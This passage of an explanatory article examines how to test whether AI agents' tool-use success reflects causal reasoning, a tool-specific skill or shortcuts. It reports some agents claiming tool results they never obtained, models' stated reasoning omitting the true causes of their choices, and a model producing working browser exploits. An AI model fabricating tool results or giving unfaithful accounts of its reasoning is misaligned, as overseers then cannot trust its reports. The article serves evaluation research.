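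Other studies also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a few similar tests will usually share more variation than dozens of different ones. Even in the second study, scores on short programming tasks had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on a hard knowledge test, though one of these two benchmarks was left out of the main analysis.

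Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a 2023 analysis of 29 models found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while a 2024 study found a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to tests that don't cover the full range of abilities. Similarly, an analysis can't find a tool-use factor if its benchmarks don't test tool use.

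Epoch AI's data did include such tests, and its second component looks somewhat like a special capability. It gives positive weight to benchmarks of office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game *Factorio*, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence its name, "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

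This is weak evidence for a special tool-use capability. The component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models, which could make models in the same family look more alike than they are. The component may also reflect one developer's priorities or working style. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a factor analysis of agent behavior, two of the three models that planned most were Claude models, and almost every OpenAI model planned less than average.

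A stronger analysis would remove the effect of general ability from the scores and check whether results on different tool-use tests still vary together. *AGC-Bench* (2026) did this for creativity. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation among 83 models in six creative domains, and it was still present after the team removed the part of each score that could be predicted from a test of reasoning with letter puzzles. But one puzzle test is an imperfect measure of general ability, so the adjusted scores probably still reflected some of it. A study of tool use would need a broader measure.

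### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the general component into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its domain versions, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, predict a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply scores rise with capability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

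The index now has versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for tool use itself. A model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 is relatively strong at mathematics. However, Epoch AI scales each version to rise at the same pace as the general index, so the versions can't show whether one skill has improved faster than others. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI added 22 benchmarks to its collection in early summer, including tests of agentic work, and that the index uses seven of the newest 13.

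### When ordinary scores predict agents badly

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks, such as searching files, processing spreadsheets and querying databases. Its 170,000 test items used randomised values and files so that models could not rely on remembered answers. Rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly. For example, newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones.

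A special capability could explain this, but so could contamination of the standard benchmarks, which would raise a model's scores on them without helping it with Roig's files. The choice of models also matters. All but one of the configurations used open models, and Roig, who works for an AI vendor, left out several strong models for lack of time.

Correlations also shrink when the models are close in ability. In the invented table, the correlation between the quiz and server repair is 0.62 for all five models but −0.14 for B, C and D alone. General ability still affects these three models' scores, but they are too similar in ability for the effect to be clear. Epoch AI's strong correlations across a wide range of models are therefore compatible with Roig's poor predictions among narrower groups.

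*APTBench* (2025) found a similar gap. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on two popular tests of knowledge and arithmetic, and the model with the best knowledge score did worse than many others at command-line tasks. A few models did well on every agent benchmark, which the team took as a sign of a shared "agentic ability". But the knowledge and arithmetic scores came from base models, while the agent scores came from versions with the further training that turns base models into assistants. The gap may therefore reflect that training, including any training with tools.

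### Five causal abilities in data analysis

None of these factors measures causal reasoning. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested it more directly, with twelve agents that could run commands and analyse data. A hidden causal model generates each problem's data and a matching story. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. An agent should decline to estimate irrigation's average effect on erosion, because the data can't separate it from the soil's effect.

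The benchmark covers five abilities: reasoning about causal structure, analysing data, stating uncertainty, abstaining when there is no justified answer, and using tools and code. Each agent took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a "hard" one of 200, three times each. Some results from the realistic exam show how uneven the agents were:

| Agent | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on whether to abstain | Median error of estimates (lower is better) |
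|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 96% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 60% | 0.186 |
| GLM 5.3 | 96% | 46% | 0.080 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 73% | 0.223 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89% | 29% | 0.267 |

The first two columns cover questions with discrete answers, such as yes or no. AI Accelerator Institute, reporting on an earlier version with six agents, wrote that the five abilities "move independently". Leban and colleagues make the weaker claim that performance "dissociates", meaning an agent can be strong in one ability and weak in another.

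The published averages support the weaker claim. Across the twelve agents, the rank correlation between overall pass rate on discrete questions and accuracy of numerical estimates is about 0.2 on the realistic exam and 0.8 on the hard one. Twelve agents are too few to estimate either figure well, but 0.8 is far from the zero expected if the two scores were independent. Safety refusals also lowered Claude Fable 5.1's pass rate on the realistic exam, and before the hard exam the team removed scenes likely to trigger them.

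Two of the five abilities provide little evidence about whether the abilities vary independently. Every agent recovered the causal structure from the stories almost perfectly, so there were no differences to compare. Tool use had no score of its own. Tool failures were the least common type of failure, and agents' tool use differed mainly in the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per task, which ranged from about 5,000 to 456,000 on the realistic exam. CausalDS therefore doesn't show whether skill with tools varies separately from causal reasoning.

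The nearest comparison is between questions that agents could answer from the story and questions that required the data files. GPT-6 Astra led on both types. On the realistic exam, however, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top half on story questions and the bottom half on data questions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did the reverse. Because tool failures were rare, these differences probably reflect skill at statistics more than skill at calling tools.

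The agents' errors are better evidence about causal reasoning than their rankings are. The subsidy in the irrigation story is an "instrument", a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. On the hard exam, agents were right about 65% of the time on problems of this type, where the effect could not be determined, and 92% of the time on another type where it also could not be determined. Economists estimate effects from instruments, but only with extra assumptions, for example that irrigation affects every field equally. Some agents may have applied this familiar method without checking its assumptions. An agent following a learned routine would make this error, as the crows did when they followed their rules about holes.

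### Where a skill comes from

The general component has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

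In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for cybersecurity, a tool-dependent skill, and that its abilities emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They compared it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which it can't have remembered from published reports.

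This is strong evidence that the skill is real and much improved. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also found the model more capable than earlier ones. The origin of the skill is harder to establish, because the two models differ in many ways and outsiders don't know what either was trained on. Anthropic's system card reports large gains on many benchmarks, which is consistent with the company's account but also with targeted training in several areas. A model "not explicitly trained" for the skill may still have practiced closely related tasks, such as finding and fixing bugs. The best evidence would come from training versions of the model with and without that practice, as in the training ablations described earlier.

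A public comparison could at least show whether the model's cyber skills exceed its general ability. But Epoch AI's documentation lists a cybersecurity value for an early version of Mythos Preview, and no general value.

### Why a common factor is hard to interpret

Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged two to twelve because both increase with age. Models' scores on different tests can rise together in the same way, since newer models are usually trained with more computing power and better data. Some of Epoch AI's data cover models released from 2019 to late 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Comparing only models released around the same time reduces this problem, but it also narrows the range of ability and weakens the correlations.

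The models are not independent either. Many share training data and methods, and several may be versions of one base model. A sample of 156 models therefore contains less information than 156 unrelated systems would. If larger models have also memorized more benchmark answers, that contamination can contribute to a general factor.

The same difference in capability produces a smaller difference in scores near a benchmark's maximum. In Epoch AI's formula with α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit more capable scores 73%. If both were three units more capable, they would score 95% and 98%, and a small error in the test could then reverse their order.

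Factor analysis also detects only what varies between models. If every model had the same special skill with tools, that skill might add ten points to each server-repair score, but it would not change any correlation or produce a tool-use factor.

Even a clear general factor doesn't show how any one model succeeds. Suppose larger models remember more server fixes and solve more mathematics problems by reasoning. The two scores would rise together across models, but the payment agent could still be restarting the service from memory.

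## What transcripts, stated reasoning and internal computation show

Besides a score, each run of the payment agent produces a transcript of what the agent did and what it wrote about its reasons. Researchers with access to the model can also examine and change the numbers it computes before each action.

### What the order of actions reveals

A transcript can rule out an explanation if the agent acted before it had the information the explanation requires. If the payment agent sets the port to 8080 before it reads the log, it can't have taken the number from the log, so it must have guessed it, remembered it or found it in the prompt. Reading the log first proves less, because the agent might have made the same edit whatever the log contained.

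Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, analysed 900 transcripts by hand, 30 for each pairing of three models with ten tasks from the office-work benchmark described earlier. In one task, the agent has to create two files in a folder without being told that the folder doesn't exist yet. It can create the folder straight away, check whether the folder exists, or try to write a file, see the error and recover. The benchmark grades only the outcome, so all three approaches get the same score. But creating the folder straight away could be pure habit, while recovering from the error shows that the agent responded to what happened.

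Roig found four recurring failures: agents acted without checking, for example by guessing how a database was organised; they replaced missing items with plausible substitutes; they were misled by irrelevant data; and they produced malformed tool calls or got stuck in loops under heavier workloads. An agent that guesses a database's layout correctly can still pass, so some successes probably also involved guessing without checking.

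DeepSeek V3.1 was the most reliable of the three models. Roig attributes this to reinforcement learning, because the older DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture and scored lower. That is consistent with a skill acquired through training, but the same training may have improved the model's general reasoning. The categories are also partly a matter of judgement, since Roig developed them while reading the transcripts.

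### How the measuring instrument changed a causal effect

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, rescored 33,583 transcripts from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The scoring program, a "structured validator", does not use a language model. Where the full transcript survives, it accepts an answer only if the agent called the right tools with the right values, made the right changes, and reported what the correct calls returned. Most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same request, so the program can recompute the results the agent should have received.

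The benchmark's earlier scores came from comparing each final answer with a reference text. Many references, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", described the task without giving the answer. A simple text-matching rule would accept almost any answer that mentioned Mumbai. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 transcripts under this rule and 5.6% under the validator. The model had run no tool in 94% of those transcripts.

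Gurram also tested how a wrong value in a tool call affects the final answer. The experiment intercepted each agent's first call and replaced one value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent could discover the change only from the result. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run with the same task and model, and the effect is

effect = P(wrong answer | value replaced) − P(wrong answer | value unchanged)

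| Scoring method | Wrong, value unchanged | Wrong, value replaced | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| One language-model judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 |
| Majority of three language-model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

All four rows describe the same 1,085 pairs of runs. The validator found 286 pairs in which only the altered run was wrong and 47 in which only the unaltered run was, so the effect is (286 − 47) / 1,085, or 22 points. The three judges found 118 and 91 such pairs, respectively. Their 95% interval, −0.2 to 5.6 points, includes zero, so a researcher who relied on them could have concluded that corrupted calls have little effect. The judges missed most of the effect mainly because they marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even in the unaltered runs, which left few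 right answers that corrupted calls could make wrong.

Human scoring had a similar weakness, because the three annotators who labelled 100 transcripts had only the same vague references. They agreed closely with one another, but the validator's labels differed from their majority label on 18 of the 85 transcripts it could check. The recomputed tool results supported the validator's label in 16 of those cases, and the other two were ambiguous. Gurram, who built the validator, also settled these disagreements, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

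After the replacement, agents failed 55% of the tasks they had answered correctly when left alone, and few noticed the problem and repeated the call correctly. An agent that understood the result as an effect of its call should be able to notice when a forecast is for the wrong city. These errors are therefore evidence against careful causal reasoning in these runs, but they are weak evidence about current agents because the models tested are old ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini.

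### Results that no tool returned

Some agents reported a tool's result without running the tool. By a conservative count, the share of transcripts with such a fabrication ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model.

The scaffold was partly responsible for the missing tool calls. In the altered runs, 469 transcripts from the commercial models had no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same piece of text, and the scaffold accepted the answer and stopped before running the request. The interface also affected how often Qwen2.5-14B used tools. It called them in 61% of transcripts with this scaffold, but in 93.5% with an interface designed for tool calls.

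Fabrication can make an agent look robust. Replacing a value raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate only from 94.9% to 95.4%, because the model seldom ran a call that could be corrupted. An earlier analysis of the same benchmark had appeared to show the model rejecting 95% of the wrong values. If the payment agent claims it restarted the service, the evaluator should therefore check the scaffold's record of executed commands.

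### The rules that models state

Asking a model to state its rule for solving a puzzle can reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in its answer. In each ConceptARC puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 of these puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for both the new grid and the rule in words. They then compared the models' rules with those that people had given in an earlier study.

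In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. Claude's rule was to take the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happens to give the right answer, but it would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, writes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, compared with about 90% for people. The paper reports that about 27% of correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

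The size of the gap between models and people is uncertain, because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules. People clearly stated the intended rule for about 74% of their correct grids, or 91% of those with a classifiable rule. At the extreme, if none of the unclassified rules was the intended one, the share of correct human grids with an unintended rule would rise from 7% to 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures rather than numbers, so they couldn't use a shortcut like picking the "second smallest" colour. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take similar shortcuts if given numbers. Their main conclusion, that a correct grid doesn't establish the intended reasoning, doesn't depend on the comparison with people.

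When the models received pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule, because they sometimes found it but failed to apply it. With access to Python, o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%.

A stated rule may differ from the one a model used. The grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined, but this is weak evidence when the grid is correct, because the intended rule and a shortcut can produce the same grid. More test grids per puzzle would help to distinguish them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the individual grids, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures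 may come from shortcuts that stopped working, and others from mistakes in applying the right rule.

### Whether stated reasoning drives the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a score for such edits in agents:

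φ = 1 − S(a, a′)

Here a is the original answer, a′ is the answer after the edit, and S is how similar they are in meaning. Suppose an evaluator changes "the port is wrong" to "the port is right" in the payment agent's reasoning. If the agent still gives the same answer, φ is zero, and that sentence probably had little influence on the answer.

An agent's answer also depends on what its tools returned. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* therefore keeps that evidence fixed and tests whether editing or removing the reasoning changes the probability that the evidence supports the final answer. If only the reasoning differs between two runs, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the reasoning.

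Editing an agent's reasoning can fail to change its action even when the agent relies on that reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that should move a file only if it is unlocked. The researchers edited each agent's reasoning to give the opposite state, then measured how strongly the model's internal activity indicated that the file was locked. For Qwen3-8B with a locked file, this measure was 8.3 after a control edit and 2.5 after the opposite-state edit, and any positive value means "locked". The opposite-state edit also typically made the command to move the file about 67 times as probable, but another command remained more likely. Across two models, the decision to move the file changed in only one pair of cases.

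The edit left the rest of the reasoning in place, including any plan the agent had already made, so the agent may have issued the same commands because it was following that plan. An evaluator who edits one sentence of the payment agent's reasoning should also edit every later sentence that depends on it, or remove those sentences and let the agent write them again.

Some robot models take in images and an instruction, then write out reasoning before they move. In two studies, this reasoning affected success to very different degrees. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave a robot a corrupted instruction, then replaced its reasoning with reasoning that fitted the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. Corrupting the reasoning but not the instruction lowered success by 20.8 points. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) describes a different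 model, which its developers had trained specifically to strengthen the link between reasoning and action. It succeeded 89% of the time with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning.

How much a written explanation influences the answer can also vary between tasks for the same kind of system. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) reports a pilot study that measured this influence on a scale where zero means that the answer bypasses the explanation. The influence was close to zero on many factual questions but reached 0.56 on some logic problems. A model may not need written steps when it can recall the answer, but they are more useful for a problem it can't solve at once.

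Reasoning can also omit the main cause of a choice. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

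A cause that a model omits from its stated reasoning may still affect what it writes. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that hints a model never mentioned gradually shifted its reasoning and continued to influence it after researchers removed them. A reader could find each step plausible without seeing what had influenced the reasoning.

As of 2026, there is no single figure for how far stated reasoning can be trusted, because its effect on actions ranges from strong to almost none, depending on the model and the task. If the payment agent writes that the service reads its settings only at start-up, the evaluator has a good hypothesis to test. That explanation is more credible if the agent also skips the restart on a service that reloads its settings automatically.

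### Reading and changing activations

Between its input and its next word, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict a fact from these numbers. To find out whether the payment agent's activations contain the fact that the two ports differ, a probe could use the formula

P(ports differ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

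where h is the list of activations, w gives each one a weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b on examples where the researcher knows the answer. If the probe then predicts correctly on new logs, the information is decodable. That doesn't mean the agent uses it.

A toy model with two activations, m and c, shows why. m is 1 when the ports differ and 0 when they match, and c is 1 when the log contains "connection refused" and 0 otherwise. The model edits the port whenever its score, 4c − 2, is above zero. A probe can read m perfectly, but changing m from 1 to 0 doesn't affect the decision. Changing c from 1 to 0 lowers the score from 2 to −2 and stops the edit. In the original payment test, m and c always have the same value, so a probe trained on those logs might read c while the researcher believes it reads m.

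Real models have the same problem on a much larger scale. They have to represent many details of their input before it is clear which ones will matter, so a probe may find the log's date as easily as its port numbers. To learn which information affects the action, researchers have to change the activations.

In one such intervention, called steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers to the activations. The numbers can come from averages over many examples:

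h′ = h + α(average for "restart" − average for "edit")

α sets the strength of the push. If the payment agent was about to call the edit tool and now calls the restart tool, this direction in its activations can control the choice. In another method, activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to find which parts of the model carry the difference.

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* describes steering eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of new pairs of tools. Without steering, the models almost never chose the target. Steering near the end of the computation could work simply by making the target tool's name more likely, so the researchers compared this difference with a direction built from the names alone.

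Other studies examine whether the model calls a tool at all. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a single direction in the model's internal representations that can be used to make calls more or less frequent without further training. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a similar direction works across different tools, subjects and ways of phrasing a request. The scaffold's prompt makes the model call a tool by default, and the content of a request can suppress the call.

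These results support one part of the special-skill explanation because they reveal an internal decision to call tools that is shared across many situations. They don't show how the model chooses a good sequence of calls. Causal reasoning, a surface cue or a remembered routine could all lead to the same internal decision. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines whether models encode the decision to use a tool before they begin their written reasoning. If they do, the reasoning could be a justification for a decision already made.

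Internal evidence may also show whether a model has learned something general, like the addition network described earlier, or a collection of local rules, like the model with the impossible street map. Mondorf and colleagues looked for shared structure in how models represent ConceptARC puzzles. The puzzles grouped by the operation they required, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when their rules were quite different, and not mainly by the intended concepts, such as "inside and outside".

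This grouping is more general than a separate memory for each puzzle, but not in the way the puzzles' designers intended. Being able to decode the groups from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses them to solve puzzles. A similar study of the payment agent could check whether its activations group faults by their cause or by the commands that repair them. Grouping by commands would fit a trained routine, but researchers would still need to change the activations to find out whether the agent uses the grouping.

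### Testing explanations by experiment

An explanation of an agent's behaviour should help us predict what the agent would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen and colleagues, in a research programme run by Anthropic, built a system called CHIVE to test explanations this way. CHIVE found the *Phineas and Ferb* example.

CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model flags unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the first model answers another 30 times. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that produced random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A full investigation costs about two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

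The researchers then tested whether tools that read activations help predict the results of these experiments. A predictor model received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The true cases were edits that had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and the false cases were edits that had changed it by at most 15 points.

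Some predictors could also use one of three tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

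| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the team put back the claims it had filtered out as vague or confounded. The tools influenced individual predictions, but the cases where they misled the predictor or missed the cause offset those where they helped.

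In one case, descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder misled a predictor about a tool call. A user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool for the channel "xqc", which was the default value for a different tool in the same prompt. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The predictor that saw only the transcript identified the default as the source of the name. But "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor that used them concluded that Gemma had chosen one.

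The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered. The distinction between decodable and used information also applies here, because the tool mostly described what Gemma had represented, while the predictor needed information about what Gemma had acted on.

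It is still unclear whether a model can explain its own behaviour better than an outsider can. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. A model trained on data about the other predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so this test gave no evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A separate study of the same two models did find evidence of such knowledge in a narrower test.

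In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why the tools may be useful despite the negative result. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a more sophisticated behaviour might have a clearer internal representation. Anthropic also uses the tools to look for beliefs, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something, and evidence of such a belief can be valuable in itself. But the team thinks causal claims based on the tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" until an experiment confirms them. Anthropic's published case studies usually don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

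A comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, apparently by Samuel Marks, who supervised the project, says the test was fair and the result is a reason to trust the tools less. It adds that the strongest case for using them is where behavioural experiments are hard to design. Deleting a phrase from the payment agent's log is easy, but checking whether the agent protects customer records only because it recognises a test would require a test realistic enough to fool it. In such cases, activations might provide evidence that is otherwise hard to obtain.

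## A worked test of one attribution

Each altered task distinguishes between some explanations of an agent's success but not others. An evaluator therefore has to combine several results to explain the payment agent's success, and should decide before running the tests what each result would mean.

### The claim and its rivals

"The agent understands servers" is too vague to test. A testable claim names the system, the tasks and the conditions:

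> When the model version, prompt and scaffold are fixed and the agent has three tools and at most ten calls, it repairs mismatched port settings because it represents how settings and restarts affect a service.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) also treats the model, scaffold and environment as one fixed configuration, because an agent's chance of success is a property of that combination.

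The claim has two alternatives. The agent may have a skill confined to tools, or it may be using a shortcut, such as remembering a fix or reacting to the error message "connection refused". Suppose the evaluator has already audited the grader and the scaffold and found no scoring flaws or hints. The evaluator then writes down what evidence would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
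|---|---|
| General causal reasoning | The agent sees 16088 in the log and keeps entering 8080, or can't say what a restart alone would do |
| Special tool-use capability | The agent solves the problem without tools about as often as with them |
| Shortcut | The agent succeeds with renamed tools and with the changed edit tool |

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) has a similar table, which pairs alternative explanations with the tests that would rule them out. It also advises researchers to publish their prompts, the number of runs, the model versions and every forecast.

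Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows why it matters with a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented the finding as robust. Someone testing the payment agent could similarly try twenty sets of new tool names and report only the set that made it fail.

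Some economists have objected that preregistration is hardly worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies, more convincingly, that the low cost makes it easier to search for a result without reporting the search. Preregistration can't stop someone from running the tests privately first, so Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand.

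### How many runs make a pass

An agent can succeed once by luck, so the evaluator should specify in the plan how many successes count as a pass. If the threshold is at least 14 successes in 20 trials, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 91% chance of passing, and one that succeeds half the time has about a 6% chance.

If the agent succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its observed rate is 80%, but its true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. For small samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

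[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.8, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the numerator is 0.896 ± 0.200 and the denominator is 1.192. The interval therefore runs from about 58% to 92%.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 62% to 98%. It fails if the agent succeeds in all 20 trials, because the interval then runs from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula produced some intervals with no width and others that extended below 0% or above 100%.

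These intervals cover only repeated attempts at the same task. To estimate performance on a wider population of faults, Milletarì and Kundu add the variation between tasks:

variance of the average = (τ² + w/N) / M

M is the number of faults, N the number of runs on each, τ² the variance in true success rates between faults, and w the average variance of a single run. Suppose the rates average 80% with a standard deviation of 25 points. Twenty runs on each of 10 faults give a standard error of 8.2 points. Ten times as many runs on the same faults lower it only to 7.9, but spreading the original 200 runs over 40 faults lowers it to 4.5. The formula assumes that the faults are a random sample, and more runs won't correct the error if they are unrepresentative.

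An average can also hide how consistent an agent is. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 22.1% of single attempts on a Chinese-chess benchmark, with a pass@3 of 38.7% and a pass^3 of 5.9%. If every position had been equally hard for the model, pass@3 would have been about 53% and pass^3 about 1%. The model therefore succeeded fairly reliably on some positions and rarely or never on others.

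The shop's owner should care most about pass^k, because customers can't pay while the agent retries. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports pass^5 for a similar reason. It leaves out pass@k, which doesn't match how the benchmark's developers expect people to use the agents.

### Combining the results by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation H after a result:

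P(H | result) = P(result | H) × P(H) / Σ P(result | H′) × P(H′)

P(H) is the probability before the result, and the sum covers every explanation on the list. All the numbers in this example are invented. The evaluator starts with probabilities of 0.3 for causal reasoning, 0.3 for a special capability and 0.4 for a shortcut, and assumes these chances of passing each test:

| Test | Causal reasoning | Special capability | Shortcut |
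|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tools renamed | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Edit tool's effect changed | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Same problem without tools | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A pass on the original task doesn't change the probabilities of the three explanations, because they all predict it equally well. If the agent then passes the next two tests, the figure for causal reasoning becomes 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.204. The same calculation gives 0.096 for a special capability and 0.012 for a shortcut. Dividing each by their total, 0.312, gives the new probabilities.

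| After the agent | Causal reasoning | Special capability | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes the original task | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| also passes with renamed tools | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| also passes with the changed effect | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| also passes without tools | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| *or* fails without tools | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

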